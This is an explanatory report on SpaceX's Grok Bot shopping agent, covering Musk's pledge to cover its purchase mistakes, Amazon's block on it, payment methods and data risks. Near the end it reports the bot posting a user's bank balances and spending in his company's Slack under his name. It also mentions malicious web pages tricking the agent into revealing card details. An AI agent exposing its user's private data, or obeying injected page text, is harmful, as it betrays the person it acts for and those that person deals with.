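# Musk's pledge to cover Grok Bot purchase losses and Amazon's block on the agent, October 2026

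## What happened in October 2026, and what is Grok Bot?

Grok Bot is an AI agent, sold by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, that can use websites and apps for its user, including to buy things online. On 15 October 2026, a user of the social network X wrote that he only had to send Grok Bot a photo of his credit card and it booked his plane ticket. Musk pledged in reply that SpaceX would compensate users if the bot bought the wrong thing or leaked their card details. The same day, another user posted a screenshot of Amazon blocking his Grok Bot. Musk told people to send the bot to other shops, where he said it would find lower prices. When a user suggested that X open its own shop, Musk mused about starting a competitor to Amazon.

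The fullest account of that day is 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese article whose title calls Amazon the strictest father of AI agents. A contributor account wrote it, not the portal's newsroom, so it warrants some care. Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026), an Indian report of 17 October, agrees with it on the Amazon complaint and on Musk's talk of a competitor.

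### AI agents and chatbots

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks itself, such as browsing a site and placing an order. A chatbot may use the same kind of model, but it returns text for a person to act on. Someone who asks a chatbot for a flight to Denver gets a list of options and still has to book the flight on the airline's site.

An agent that receives the same request opens the site itself and works in a loop. The model takes in the request and the current state of the screen, then picks the next step, such as clicking or typing text. Other software performs that step, and the model receives the new state of the screen. This continues until the task is complete or the agent needs its user.

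The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters most when something goes wrong. A reader has a chance to catch a chatbot's false statement before acting on it, but an agent may already have bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. An agent also needs things a chatbot doesn't, including access to the user's accounts, a means of payment and access to websites. The October dispute was about payment and website access.

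SpaceX sells both a chat app, Grok, and an agent, Grok Bot. According to *Frequently asked questions* by SpaceXAI, the company's AI unit, the two are separate apps, and the bots complete work with a computer and connected tools, while an assistant would only answer questions. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) similarly described the launch as a step from answering prompts toward doing the work.

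### How Grok Bot works

Grok Bot came out in beta on 11 August 2026. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), it began as an internal prototype that spread through the company. The announcement's examples were office tasks. One bot updates sales records from call transcripts, another processes invoices that arrive in Gmail, and a third reproduces a software bug and files the ticket. Consumer shopping became prominent later, with public examples such as the plane ticket and Musk's Lego order.

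A user creates one or more bots and messages them from a phone or desktop app. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* describes the bots working on a persistent cloud computer, a machine in a data centre with its own browser, command line and file system that keeps running when the user closes their laptop. Files and sign-ins stay on it between tasks. Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* adds that each user's work runs in a separate virtual machine, and that the apps on the user's own devices are only for chat, review and approvals.

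That separation applies only between users. All the bots in one account share the same browser cookies, files and logged-in sessions, so signing in to a shop for one bot signs in all of them. SpaceXSI warns customers against using separate bots as a security boundary.

The bots reach outside services in two ways. Gmail, Slack, Notion and many others have connectors, which the user authorises once. Cursor's servers then hold the login token, so the bot can use the service without receiving the token. Where no connector exists, the bot uses the browser as a person would, finding and clicking buttons on the page. At launch, SpaceXAI advertised this as a way to use platforms that lack a clean API, the interface a site provides for other programs.

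Grok Bot can reach most of the web through a browser, but SpaceXSI says in its FAQ that a site may block automation and that some sites refuse all traffic from cloud computers. The bot is then supposed to hand the step back to its user.

To sign in to a site, a bot first tries a login the user has saved in Vault, Grok Bot's store for passwords and cards. If that doesn't work, it tries a connected password manager, then sends the user a form. In each case the password goes into the page without the bot seeing it. A human still has to complete some steps, such as a passkey, a bank's card verification or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from machines) that the bot cannot get past. The user takes control of the cloud computer, completes the step and gives control back. Payment works similarly, with a card or a wallet such as Link, from the payments company Stripe.

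How much of this the user sees depends on the settings. An AI-based feature called Auto Review checks each action before the bot takes it. According to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, most actions "run on their own", and the bot shows an approval card for the rest. Auto Review is on by default, but users can switch it off unless their employer requires it. The same guidance recommends that users set explicit limits on certain kinds of action, including purchases.

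Grok Bot chooses a model for each task, which may be one of SpaceXSI's own or one from an outside supplier, so it does not necessarily run on a Grok model. Users cannot pick the model or see which one handled a task, so someone whose bot orders the wrong item would have no easy way to find out whose model was used.

Some of these features may have worked differently on the day of Musk's pledge. SpaceXSI has changed the product often, and it last revised its answers to common questions on 12 November and its security guidance on 23 November.

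### Who can use it, and at what price

At launch, only subscribers to three of the more expensive plans had access: SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. (Cursor is an AI code editor, now part of SpaceX.) Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot is live* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to the company's website, recorded prices of $200 a month for Cursor Ultra and $120 a month per seat for the Teams plan. By 21 August, ten days after the launch, Tech Dev Notes (2026) had logged a change to Cursor's help pages that extended access to Cursor Pro+, SuperGrok Plus and every member of a self-serve Cursor team.

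SpaceX had evidently rewritten the launch announcement by late September. *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026) quoted a version on 28 September that lists ordinary SuperGrok and Cursor Pro among the eligible plans, while eWeek's report from the day after the launch lists only the original three. The later text therefore makes the bot's initial audience look much larger than it was.

The current prices date from 12 October, three days before the pledge. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) presented a single plan covering Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid features of X. Cursor's *Plans and billing* lists which tiers include the bot.

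| Tier | Price per month | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No |
| Plus | $8 | No |
| Premium | $30 | Yes |
| Super | $100 | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | Yes |

The subscription fee covers computing work, which SpaceXSI meters against a weekly allowance. On the new plans, Grok Bot shares that allowance with Cursor and the Grok apps, and customers who run out can buy more with prepaid credit. Customers pay separately for anything the bot buys in a shop. Existing subscribers may keep their older plans, and the bot is free to try on some accounts. Grok Bot was previously available on desktops and iPhones, and now also has apps for Android and Linux.

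### Why SpaceX answers for it

SpaceX, a rocket company, is behind the shopping agent Grok Bot because of two acquisitions. In February 2026 it bought xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok, on undisclosed terms (Fortune, 2026). Its purchase of Cursor was public by mid-June, when Tsai led a post with the news, and Cursor joined the group in August.

Grok Bot carries Grok's name, but customers sign in with a Cursor account, the bots run in Cursor's cloud, and the written terms are on Cursor's website. Kun Chen, an X user whom Tsai quotes, was "80% sure" that Cursor's product team had built the bot and that SpaceX had rebranded it after the acquisition. That is an outsider's guess, though the account system is consistent with it. SpaceX owns both the Grok and Cursor businesses, and Musk named SpaceX in his pledge.

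The AI unit has had three names within the year, which makes its documents confusing to compare. It was xAI before the purchase and SpaceXAI by the August launch. On 4 October, Musk agreed to an X user's suggestion to rename it SpaceXSI, according to *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. In September, President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly that US documents would use the term "super" instead of "artificial" intelligence.

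The new name caught on within about a week. *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription* (Moon, 2026) used it on 13 October, and two days later *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) spelled it out as SpaceX Super Intelligence, the unit formerly known as xAI.

### Timeline, August to November 2026

Several of these events involve other companies' agents and are included because they established the conditions Grok Bot faced at Amazon. Their dates come from 凤凰网. Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant, made by the company Perplexity, and Muse is Meta's personal AI agent.

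| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | SpaceX's AI unit launches Grok Bot in beta. |
| August | Cursor joins SpaceX. |
| August | A US appeals court overturns an order that had barred Comet's agent from protected parts of Amazon. |
| By 21 August | Access widens to Cursor Pro+, SuperGrok Plus and all self-serve Cursor teams. |
| 28 August | Grok Bot gains payment through Link. |
| 10 September | The appeals court refuses Amazon's request for a rehearing. |
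| 20 September | Amazon begins to block Muse, less than two weeks after its launch. |
| By 28 September | Access extends to SuperGrok and Cursor Pro. |
| 4 October | Musk says that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI. |
| 12 October | SpaceXSI introduces The X Subscription, with Grok Bot from $30 a month. |
| 13 October | Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, opens its product catalogue to more AI agents. |
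| 15 October, about 05:57 UTC | Musk pledges that SpaceX will cover purchase mistakes and card leaks. |
| 15 October, about 12:53 UTC | Musk answers a complaint about Amazon's block with the idea of a competitor. |
| 12 November | SpaceXSI updates its answers to common questions about Grok Bot. |
| 23 November | SpaceXSI updates its guidance on approvals and payment details. |

The two clock times on 15 October are calculated from the posts' numeric identifiers. The leading part of an X post's identifier counts the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Dividing the identifier by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22), dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time of posting in milliseconds since the start of 1970.

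Kun Chen's post can be used to test the method. Its identifier converts to 23:24 UTC on 11 August, about five hours after Tech Dev Notes logged the launch. That timing is plausible, because people would probably have been speculating about the bot's origins then.

The derived times place the pledge almost seven hours before the remark about a competitor, although the Amazon story comes first in the Chinese account. Accounts may also differ on the date because 05:57 UTC on 15 October was still 22:57 on 14 October in California.

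### What the record does not show

Nobody has said when Amazon's block began. It must have started between Grok Bot's launch on 11 August and the complaint on 15 October, a span of about nine weeks. It may have started late in that period, because the user who proposed an X shop had a bot just for handling Amazon returns and no longer knew what to do with it. Presumably that bot had been able to access the site until shortly before.

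It is also unclear how many users encountered the block. Sakshi Post traces the story to a claim by a single X user. The Chinese article describes a screenshot of the warning that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent breached terms the customer had accepted. That is decent evidence that Amazon stopped at least one Grok Bot, but it does not establish that Amazon was stopping all of them.

The story that prompted the pledge has even less support. It is one customer's description of his own purchase, and the published account gives neither the airline nor the price. Musk was responding to a booking that had gone well, so the exchange doesn't show how SpaceX would treat one that had gone badly.

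## What did Musk's Lego order show, and what did it expose?

Four days before he pledged to cover Grok Bot's mistakes, Musk had the bot buy Lego and posted screenshots of the order to show how easy it was. The purchase appears to have gone through. But the screenshots included an email address, two postal addresses and part of a card number, and most press coverage focused on these details.

### The two posts

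Musk advertised the feature some hours before he demonstrated it. *Elon Musk Tries to Convince Followers* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the first post, in which he told people to take a picture of their credit card and drop it in the chat. Grok Bot would then "scour the Internet for the best deal" on whatever they wanted to buy, and place the order.

In the second post, Musk wrote that he had just asked the bot to research the most fun Lego Star Wars kits for young children and order them, adding, "As easy as that." According to Raw Story's *'Just canceled your order'* (2026), the attached screenshots showed Lego's confirmation page and the bot confirming an order of five sets for $241.34 on his American Express card.

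Musk posted the card-photo advice at about 21:04 UTC on 10 October and the Lego order at about 05:35 UTC on 11 October. Both times are calculated from the posts' identifiers, as for the pledge. Most reports date the Lego post to Sunday the 11th, though it was still the evening of the 10th in California when he posted it.

It isn't clear that Musk followed his own advice. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk be akarta mutatni, milyen menő a Grok*, a Hungarian article of 13 October, reports that he photographed both sides of his card before the bot placed the order. No other report includes that detail. The screenshots showed which card was charged, but a card saved earlier in Vault could have produced the same confirmation.

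### What the screenshots contained

The Yeshiva World's *AI DEMO BACKFIRES* has the fullest list in English. An Israeli report, גינזבורג (2026), in *מאסק ביקש מגרוק להזמין לו לגו, וחשף את פרטיו האישיים*, matches it and adds that the delivery address was in Austin. Together they give:

- the Lego order number
- the purchase itself, five items for $241.34
- a delivery address in Austin, Texas
- a separate billing address, also in Texas
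- an email address
- the type of card, American Express, and its last four digits

*Elon Musk révèle involontairement ses données personnelles* (Amoussou, 2026) lists the same items. Other outlets list fewer. Raw Story and PCWPlus, for example, leave out the email address, and the headline of *Brain Genius Elon Musk Posts Private Info To X App* (Marquis, 2026), a Jalopnik article of 15 October, mentions only the email address and the card digits. None of them reports a full card number, expiry date, security code or password.

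The reports contradict each other on whether Musk tried to hide anything. PCWPlus describes the two addresses as blurred but perfectly legible, whereas Landymore and Amoussou both wrote that Musk posted the image uncensored. PCWPlus may have seen a copy that someone else had blurred. Either way, people could read the addresses.

PCWPlus found the Lego post still online on 13 October, two days after it went up. There appears to be no report of Musk removing either post.

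### Musk's reply and the public reaction

Musk objected to the claim that he had revealed his home. "I don't live there," he wrote in a reply quoted by Raw Story. He said that his security team received mail at the address and that other people had already made it public several times. Ginzburg (גינזבורג) quotes a second, shorter reply, in which Musk called it the address that gets his mail. The two replies are compatible, but they concern only one of the two addresses in the screenshots, and Musk doesn't seem to have commented on the other.

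The correction travelled slowly. On the morning of 12 October, the headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Shows Off Grok's Online Shopping Skills* (2026) still called it his home address. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Trolled and Mocked Online After He 'Doxxes Himself'* (2026), which came out that afternoon, included his denial. (To dox someone is to publish their private details, usually against their will.)

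Most reactions on X were mocking. International Cyber Digest, a computer security account, joked about "broadcasting my home address and order details to 242 million followers". Aaron Fritschner, chief of staff to a Democratic congressman, recalled that Musk had once banned journalists from the platform for discussing an account that tracked his jet.

X users raised a more practical objection to the card-photo post. In a Community Note, a user-written correction attached to the post, they wrote that xAI "explicitly warns users not to include personal information in prompts". According to Amoussou, the users judged Musk's advice contrary to xAI's rules, but the words Raw Story quotes describe a warning, which is weaker than a prohibition. Still, Musk was encouraging customers to do something his company had advised against.

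He had made a similar mistake before. In June 2025 he posted drug-test results to rebut press reports about his drug use, and they included the last four digits of his Social Security number, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk accidentally doxxes himself while sharing results of drug test*.

### What a stranger could do with the details

An order number is useful mainly at the shop that issued it. When customers contact a shop without logging in, its support staff or software often check their identity by asking for details only the customer should know, such as the order number and the matching email address or postcode. Musk's screenshots showed all of these, and Amoussou considers them enough to request changes from Lego's customer service.

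About three and a half hours after Musk's Lego post, a YouTuber called Enderman said he had cancelled the order. His evidence was screenshots in which he appeared to give Musk's order number to Lego's AI support assistant and ask it to cancel. Musk replied about three hours later that the order had not been cancelled. Another user then claimed to have restored the order, added 400 more of the same product and redirected the delivery to Little St James, the island Jeffrey Epstein once owned.

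Amoussou notes that such claims are unconfirmed. Enderman's is plausible, because a shop might accept an order number as proof of identity for a cancellation. But a picture of a chat is easy to fake, and even a real one would prove only that he made the request. The second story seems to be a joke, since 400 extra sets would need a new payment. If Enderman did succeed, the fault was in Lego's identity check, and an order placed by a person would have been equally exposed.

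The email address makes phishing easier, where someone poses as a trusted sender to get a password or card details. A scammer could have emailed Musk as Lego, quoted the real order number, the total and the last four digits of his card, and asked him to re-enter the card because the payment had failed. Most people would take those details as a sign that the message was genuine. The address may also be his username on other sites, but a stranger would still need the password, and a reset link would normally go to his inbox.

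A delivery address lets strangers send things or turn up in person. גינזבורג points out that this is a risk even if Musk lives elsewhere, because whoever handles the mail there could receive dangerous parcels or a flood of unwanted ones. She found no sign of a specific threat.

Four digits of a card number aren't enough to buy anything, because an American Express number has 15 and online shops usually also ask for the expiry date and security code. Some shops have the card issuer check the billing address entered at checkout against the one on file, so the address would help a thief, but only one who already had the full card number.

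The last four digits are more useful for answering a security question. In 2012, hackers took over the Apple account of Mat Honan, a writer at *Wired*, after giving Apple's phone support his billing address and the last four digits of his card. Apple suspended password resets by phone soon afterwards. Musk's screenshots contained both details, so anyone who saved them could exploit a company that still relied on such information.

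### Did the bot leak anything?

Musk published the details himself. The Yeshiva World writes that they became public through his screenshot, not through any reported breach of Grok. Much of the other coverage conflated the two. For example, רוזן (2026), in *טעות גורלית*, uses the incident to illustrate the risks of AI tools with access to payment details. A reader replied in the comments that the same thing would have happened if Musk had ordered the sets himself and shared the result.

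Anyone who orders from Lego has to provide an address, an email address and a payment method, and the confirmation page shows much of this information. Musk's demonstration is therefore not evidence that Grok Bot leaks data, or that it keeps data safe. The dangers of storing a photo of a card are a separate issue.

The incident is better evidence about order confirmations, which contain far more information than people tend to notice. They let a customer check everything about a purchase in one place, so a single screenshot can contain enough to impersonate that customer to the shop. Agents could make such screenshots more common, because a person who never visits the checkout page may want proof that the agent placed the order, and a screenshot of the confirmation is convenient and easy to post. Musk could have made his point equally well with the image cropped to the five sets and the total.

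### What the order proves about the bot's shopping

The screenshots are good evidence that Grok Bot can complete a purchase at a large shop. It found products that fit a loose description, put five of them in a basket and reached a confirmation page.

It is unknown how much of this the bot did alone. PCWPlus calls the purchase fully automated, but Amoussou, גינזבורג and The Yeshiva World note that the screenshot doesn't show whether Musk approved the payment himself. He may also have completed a login or a card check, as Grok Bot's users sometimes have to.

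The Lego order is a single example, and Musk, who owns the company selling the bot, chose to publish it. He would have had little reason to post a failed attempt, so the order doesn't show how often the bot succeeds. Lego's site was also a fairly easy test, with one brand and no competing sellers.

The order shows almost nothing about whether the bot can find the best price. Musk had advertised that it would search the whole internet for the best deal, but by his own account he asked for the most fun sets, with no mention of the cheapest. The bot bought them from the manufacturer, and other retailers often sell Lego for less. None of the reports describes the bot checking another shop. It may not have been able to check Amazon, depending on when Amazon's block began.

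Removing Austin's 8.25% sales tax from the $241.34 total leaves $222.95, which could be the sum of five prices ending in 99 cents. Musk therefore probably paid the prices listed on Lego's site, with free delivery and no discount code. Those prices may have been the best available that night, but to show it he would have had to publish other shops' prices for the same five sets.

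## How does Grok Bot pay for a purchase?

Grok Bot can pay with a temporary card number from Link, Stripe's digital wallet, or it can type in the user's own card details. With Link, the bot cannot pay until the user approves an amount. Musk recommended a version of the second method in October, when he told people to send the bot a photo of their card, which gives it everything it needs to pay from the start.

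### Paying through Link

SpaceX added Link to Grok Bot for users in the United States on 28 August 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot Desktop Stable* (2026) logged the new desktop version at 02:49 UTC on the 29th, still the evening of the 28th in America. The entry lists virtual cards, with "approved", "denied" and "needs auth" among the possible outcomes of a request.

Link describes the process in its help pages for agent users, and it works like this:

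1. The user connects the wallet. They sign in to Link, add a card or bank account, and set up a passkey, which lets them confirm their identity with a fingerprint or face scan. The bot gets permission to request payments, but not the card or bank details.
2. The user asks for a product. The bot finds it, adds it to the basket and goes to the checkout. At this point it can see whatever the shop's pages show, including the price and the delivery address.
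3. The bot sends Link a spend request, which states the maximum it wants to spend.
4. The user sees the amount and approves or denies it with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. Link does not accept a password here, because it wants proof that a human is approving the payment.
5. If the user approves, Link places a hold for that amount on their real card and gives the bot a one-time card. The bot sees this temporary number and uses it to pay.
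6. Link charges the real card for the final cost, and the purchase appears in the user's Link history.

The bot receives the real card number at none of these steps. Link gives two different deadlines for approval, 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another, so 10 is the safer assumption. If the request expires, the bot buys nothing and has to ask again.

Link can also give an agent a Shared Payment Token instead of a card, according to Hill in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe's launch post for the wallet. The token is a code that stands in for the customer's payment method. Both the card and the token can carry limits on the amount, currency and merchant, so a thief who copied the card number after the purchase would have little use for it.

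With Link, the payment method depends on the shop. When Meta connected its agent Muse to Link, Stripe explained that Muse could use the customer's saved payment method at the more than a million businesses that accept Link, and that Link would issue a single-use virtual card for purchases elsewhere. The same announcement named Grok Bot as another agent that uses Link, so its payments presumably work the same way.

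It is less clear whether users will always have to approve each purchase. Hill wrote that every request needed the person's review, but that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and decide when an agent could act alone. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* already advertises an option to approve a budget "and let your agent handle the rest", but according to the help pages, every purchase still needs approval. The budget option may be newer than those pages, or only some agents may offer it. There is no sign yet that Grok Bot does.

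### Paying with a photo of the card

The user attaches a photo of their card to a chat message and tells the bot what to buy. An AI model that accepts images then has to read the card number, expiry date, name and security code. Most Visa and Mastercard cards have the security code on the back, so the bot may need two photos. American Express usually prints its four-digit code on the front.

If the model misreads one digit of the card number, the payment will fail. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which software tests with the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. For a valid number, the total is a multiple of 10. For example, 4242 4242 4242 4242, a number that developers use for testing, gives 80. If the model read the final 2 as a 7, the total would be 85 and the checkout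 page would reject the number. The expiry date and security code have no check digit, so the card issuer has to catch mistakes in those.

The bot then types the details into the checkout form, as a person would. This looks like an ordinary card payment to the shop. If the bank requires the cardholder to confirm the payment in an app or with a code, the user has to take over. Otherwise, the payment can go through without anyone doing anything more.

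The photo method has the advantage of not requiring a Link account. Link offers agent payments only to people who opened their accounts in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore, and it rejects some cards that work in its ordinary checkout. A photo could work with any card the shop accepts.

### What SpaceX's instructions cover

SpaceX's instructions for Grok Bot do not explain how to pay with a card photo. In the versions from October, when Musk was recommending the method, SpaceXSI told users that the bot should hand them control of its cloud computer for "payment confirmations". Its guide to using the computer also listed "a payment or identity check" among the steps a user might have to complete. Users who followed these instructions would have completed the payment step themselves.

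The October guidance warned users not to send passwords or one-time codes in chat, but it didn't mention card numbers or photos of cards. It also didn't mention Link, which Grok Bot had supported for weeks. The guidance was evidently out of date, so it is weak evidence about which payment methods worked at the time.

By 23 November, SpaceXSI was telling users to keep payment details out of the chat altogether. That advice rules out the photo method, at least as Musk described it. SpaceXSI has not said whether his posts prompted the change. Its current guide instead lists these ways to pay:

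- a card saved in Vault
- a card entered in a Secure Form, which the bot sends when it needs the details
- a connected wallet, such as Link, X Money or Shop Pay (the last of these for Shopify stores)

A card saved in Vault has some of the same drawbacks as a photo. SpaceXSI says the bot can see the card's number and security code in the Grok Bot app, so that it can type them at checkout, and can use the card without asking for approval each time. Users who want to approve every payment can avoid saving their card by leaving the box for saving it unticked when they fill in a Secure Form.

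Cursor contradicts part of this in its guide for companies, where it says the bot fills in both logins and cards without seeing them. SpaceXSI is probably right, because it distinguishes logins from cards and explains why the bot needs the card number. Cursor may have mistakenly applied the password rule to cards.

Link isn't involved when Grok Bot pays with a card photo, so Link's approval step doesn't apply. Grok Bot's own check, Auto Review, might still stop the purchase, but in its October FAQ, SpaceXSI promised only that consequential actions "can stop for approval", depending on the tool and the risk. It advised users to add an "Ask first" rule for purchases, which always makes the bot ask as long as Auto Review is on.

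Without that rule, a user can't be sure that the bot will ask. Auto Review takes the user's request into account, so it might allow a payment after a message such as "book the cheapest one". Pressing "Always allow" on an earlier purchase could have the same effect, because it saves a rule that lets similar actions run automatically.

Even when Auto Review does prompt the user, it offers weaker protection than Link. The bot already has the card number, so it can go ahead with any purchase that Auto Review fails to detect. With Link, the bot has no card and cannot pay if the approval screen fails to appear.

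### One flight, booked both ways

Suppose a user in Austin wants to visit Denver from Friday 6 November to Sunday 8 November. The bot finds a return ticket for $284.

The bot enters the passenger's details on the airline's site and requests $284 through Link. The user gets a notification, checks the amount and approves it with a face scan. Link then gives the bot a temporary card number, which the bot uses to pay the airline. If the fare has risen to $310 in the meantime, the payment should fail, and the bot has to send a new request.

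To pay with a photo of a card, the user sends the photo with the request. The bot enters the same passenger details, then types the real card number. If the fare has risen to $310, the bot could pay it, and the user might find out from the confirmation email unless Auto Review or the bank had prompted them first.

| | Link | Card photo |
|---|---|---|
| Payment data exposed to the bot | A temporary card number or a payment token | The real card number, expiry date, security code and name |
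| Approval | The user approves the amount before the bot can pay | Auto Review may ask; an "Ask first" rule makes it ask |
| Spending limit | The approved amount, within Link's own limit | The credit limit on the card |
| Reuse of the number | None after the purchase | Possible until the card expires or the issuer replaces it |
| Cancelling the bot's access | Disconnect the bot in the Link app, which also cancels unused cards | Delete the photo and, to be certain, get a new card |
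| Cancelling the ticket | Depends on the airline | Depends on the airline |

Refunds are simpler with the photo, because the airline can return the money directly to the user's card. With Link, the airline may send it to the temporary card, and Link then has to pass it on. Link advises customers to keep the airline's refund confirmation in case the money doesn't arrive.

Link's spending limit could also block a more expensive booking. Link sets the limit according to the agent and the customer's purchase history, and customers cannot raise it. *Agentic Payments*, a guide from Vellum, whose agent also uses Link, gives a maximum of $500 per request. Under that limit, the bot could buy one $284 ticket but not two in the same payment. Vellum also warns that a failed checkout uses up the temporary card, so the user has to approve another one.

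Grok Bot's limit may not be $500. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some purchases by agents exceeded $10,000 in late November. If those went through Link, the $500 limit either didn't apply to every agent or was out of date by then.

### What approval does not catch

A user who approves a payment in Link approves only the amount. Suppose the bot mistakenly picks Thursday 5 November for the outbound flight, and the fare is still $284. The user sees the expected amount and approves it. Link warns customers about this and holds them responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it first showed them. It refers complaints about an agent's choice to the agent's maker, in this case SpaceX.

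A spend request can include a description of the purchase, which the bot writes. If the bot misunderstood the user's request, the description would probably contain the wrong date, and a careful user might spot it. But if the bot understood the request and clicked on the wrong day, the description might contain the right date while the basket held the wrong ticket.

The amount charged can also change after the user approves the purchase, because the request sets a maximum. The bot might ask for $320 to leave room for taxes and fees. The airline could then raise the fare by $36, or the bot could add a seat reservation, and the payment would still go through. A charge above $320 should fail, though Link tells customers what to do if a shop charges more than they approved.

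Approval also doesn't mean that the purchase succeeded. The bot might not receive the card, or the airline might not take the booking. Link tells customers to check the shop's order history before they approve another request for the same purchase, since they could otherwise pay for two tickets.

The best protection against a wrong date is to check the booking. A user can tell Grok Bot to stop before payment and show the dates, airports and total, or can open the bot's cloud computer and look at the airline's checkout page. Both checks work with either payment method, but they must happen before the bot pays. SpaceXSI notes that approving an action does not reverse work the bot has already done.

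### How much agents buy through Link

Agents are buying more through Link, and some of the growth probably comes from newly connected agents such as Grok Bot and Muse. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that about 70 agents used Link when Stripe analysed their spending in September, and about 200 did by mid-October. Agents were still a small part of Link's business, which had 300 million users, but Hill told Konrad that the volume was "becoming very material". Yang, in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*, describes the card companies as worried about Stripe's lead in agent payments.

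Agent purchases kept growing in November. According to Faisal, Stripe's chief economist reported that agents spent 95% more on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, making 71% more purchases for 49% more shoppers. The average purchase was therefore about 14% larger, and each shopper's agent made about 15% more purchases. A third of these shoppers were buying through an agent for the first time.

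## What can go wrong when an AI agent holds a photo of your card?

A photo of both sides of a credit card usually contains everything a stranger needs to use it online. If a customer sends that photo to Grok Bot, copies may remain after the purchase, and the bot may later show the details to the wrong people. A malicious web page could trick the bot into revealing the details, and a fake shop could collect them at checkout. There seems to be no public report of any of this happening to a Grok Bot user's card number, but two weeks before Musk's pledge, the bot posted a customer's bank balances in the customer's company chat.

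### Why a photo is enough to buy things

An online shop can't inspect the card, so it asks for the number, the expiry date and usually the name and security code. Card issuers print the code on the card but leave it out of the magnetic stripe, so a thief who copies the stripe at a petrol pump doesn't get it. Shops treat a correct code as a sign that the buyer has the card in hand, but anyone with a photo of the card can enter the code too.

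Some purchases also require a matching billing address or the cardholder's confirmation to the bank. The billing address is often the same as the delivery address, which the bot already has. European banks have to ask for confirmation for many online payments, while American shops ask for it less often, so a photo of an American card is generally more useful to a thief.

Unlike typing the card number, taking a photo also leaves copies outside Grok Bot. The photo stays in the phone's photo library, and many phones automatically upload it to a cloud backup. Other apps may have permission to read the library.

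### The card industry's rule on security codes

The card industry considers the security code too sensitive for shops to keep. Its Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) lets a shop store card numbers if it protects them, but the shop must discard the code, even if encrypted, once the issuer has authorised the payment. The main exception is for card issuers and the companies that help them issue cards. A thief who breaks into a shop's customer database therefore shouldn't find any codes there.

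PCI DSS is an industry standard that the card networks enforce mainly through contracts. The networks impose it on the banks that handle payments for shops, and those banks impose it on the shops and their contractors. It doesn't bind cardholders, who can keep photos of their own cards for as long as they like.

It is unclear whether the rule covers a card photo in a Grok Bot chat. The standard applies broadly to businesses that store, process or transmit card data, and SpaceX's systems do all three when a bot pays with a photo. But it defines a service provider as a business that handles card data on behalf of another entity, in practice usually a shop or a bank, and Grok Bot acts for the cardholder. SpaceX is a merchant when it charges for its own subscriptions, but not when the bot buys from another company, such as Lego.

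Other products that store card details for the cardholder also keep security codes. The password manager 1Password has a field for them, and Google's Chrome browser can save them, which makes it harder to argue that SpaceX would be breaking the rule. But those products put the code in an encrypted field designed for it, while a photo in a chat is an attachment among ordinary messages. Whatever the standard requires of SpaceX, storing the photo defeats the standard's purpose, because a thief who found it would get the card number and the code together.

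### Where copies of the photo may remain

Under section 4 of Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, Grok Bot may retain customer data, files, browser sessions, credentials and memory in a persistent cloud environment. A user's bots may all share that environment, and deleting a bot may not delete the shared files, sessions or credentials. The customer is responsible for deleting them.

The product's guide, Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, makes it possible to work out roughly where a card photo would go. Users can attach images to a message, and Cursor stores conversations outside the cloud computer. The photo therefore probably stays with the conversation at first. It may also reach other places:

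- The bot may save a copy in the shared workspace on the cloud computer, where every other bot on the account can open it.
- It may send the image directly to another bot as part of a handoff.
- It may write the card number into its memory, which holds "important facts" and summaries of past work. A user who says "remember this card for next time" is asking for exactly that.
- An outside company may process the image, since Grok Bot sometimes uses other suppliers' models.

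Auto Review would not necessarily catch the third of these. SpaceXSI gives memory writes as an example of something it does not review.

Deleting the bot removes its conversation, and probably the photo with it, but not a copy in the workspace. Resetting the cloud computer is even less reliable, because the conversation remains and Cursor rebuilds the computer from its last saved data, which could restore a saved copy of the photo. A customer who wants to remove every copy has to delete the conversation, search the workspace and ask any bot that used the card to forget it.

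SpaceXSI says Grok Bot requires data storage and does not support Legacy Privacy Mode, an older Cursor setting that limits what the company keeps. A customer's Cursor account settings determine whether SpaceX may use their data to train models.

Each user has a separate computer, so another customer's bot should have no way to reach the photo. The more likely risks are a break-in at the company or a thief getting into the customer's account. Grok Bot's search tool finds old messages and files across all of a user's bots, so an intruder could use it to look for the photo.

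Bots shared by colleagues are a less obvious risk. According to Cursor's overview of the product, a shared bot usually works on the computer of the person chatting with it. A bot that a colleague set up for work could therefore reach a card photo saved there for a personal purchase.

### How Grok Bot posted Shane Mac's finances in Slack

On 1 October 2026, Grok Bot posted a detailed account of tech founder and investor Shane Mac's personal finances in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. The bot used Mac's account, so the message appeared to come from him. He described the incident on X on 6 October, a date calculated from the post's identifier, and wrote that it had scared him.

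Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified*, described the screenshots that Mac published. The bot had produced a "monthly financial audit" that listed his bank balances and broke down his spending. The spending included payments towards his card debt and a home gym he was building in a barn, detailed down to the septic tank drains. Mac told the bot that it had just posted his personal checking account in the executives' channel. The bot replied that the mistake was its own and that it would delete the message if it was still up.

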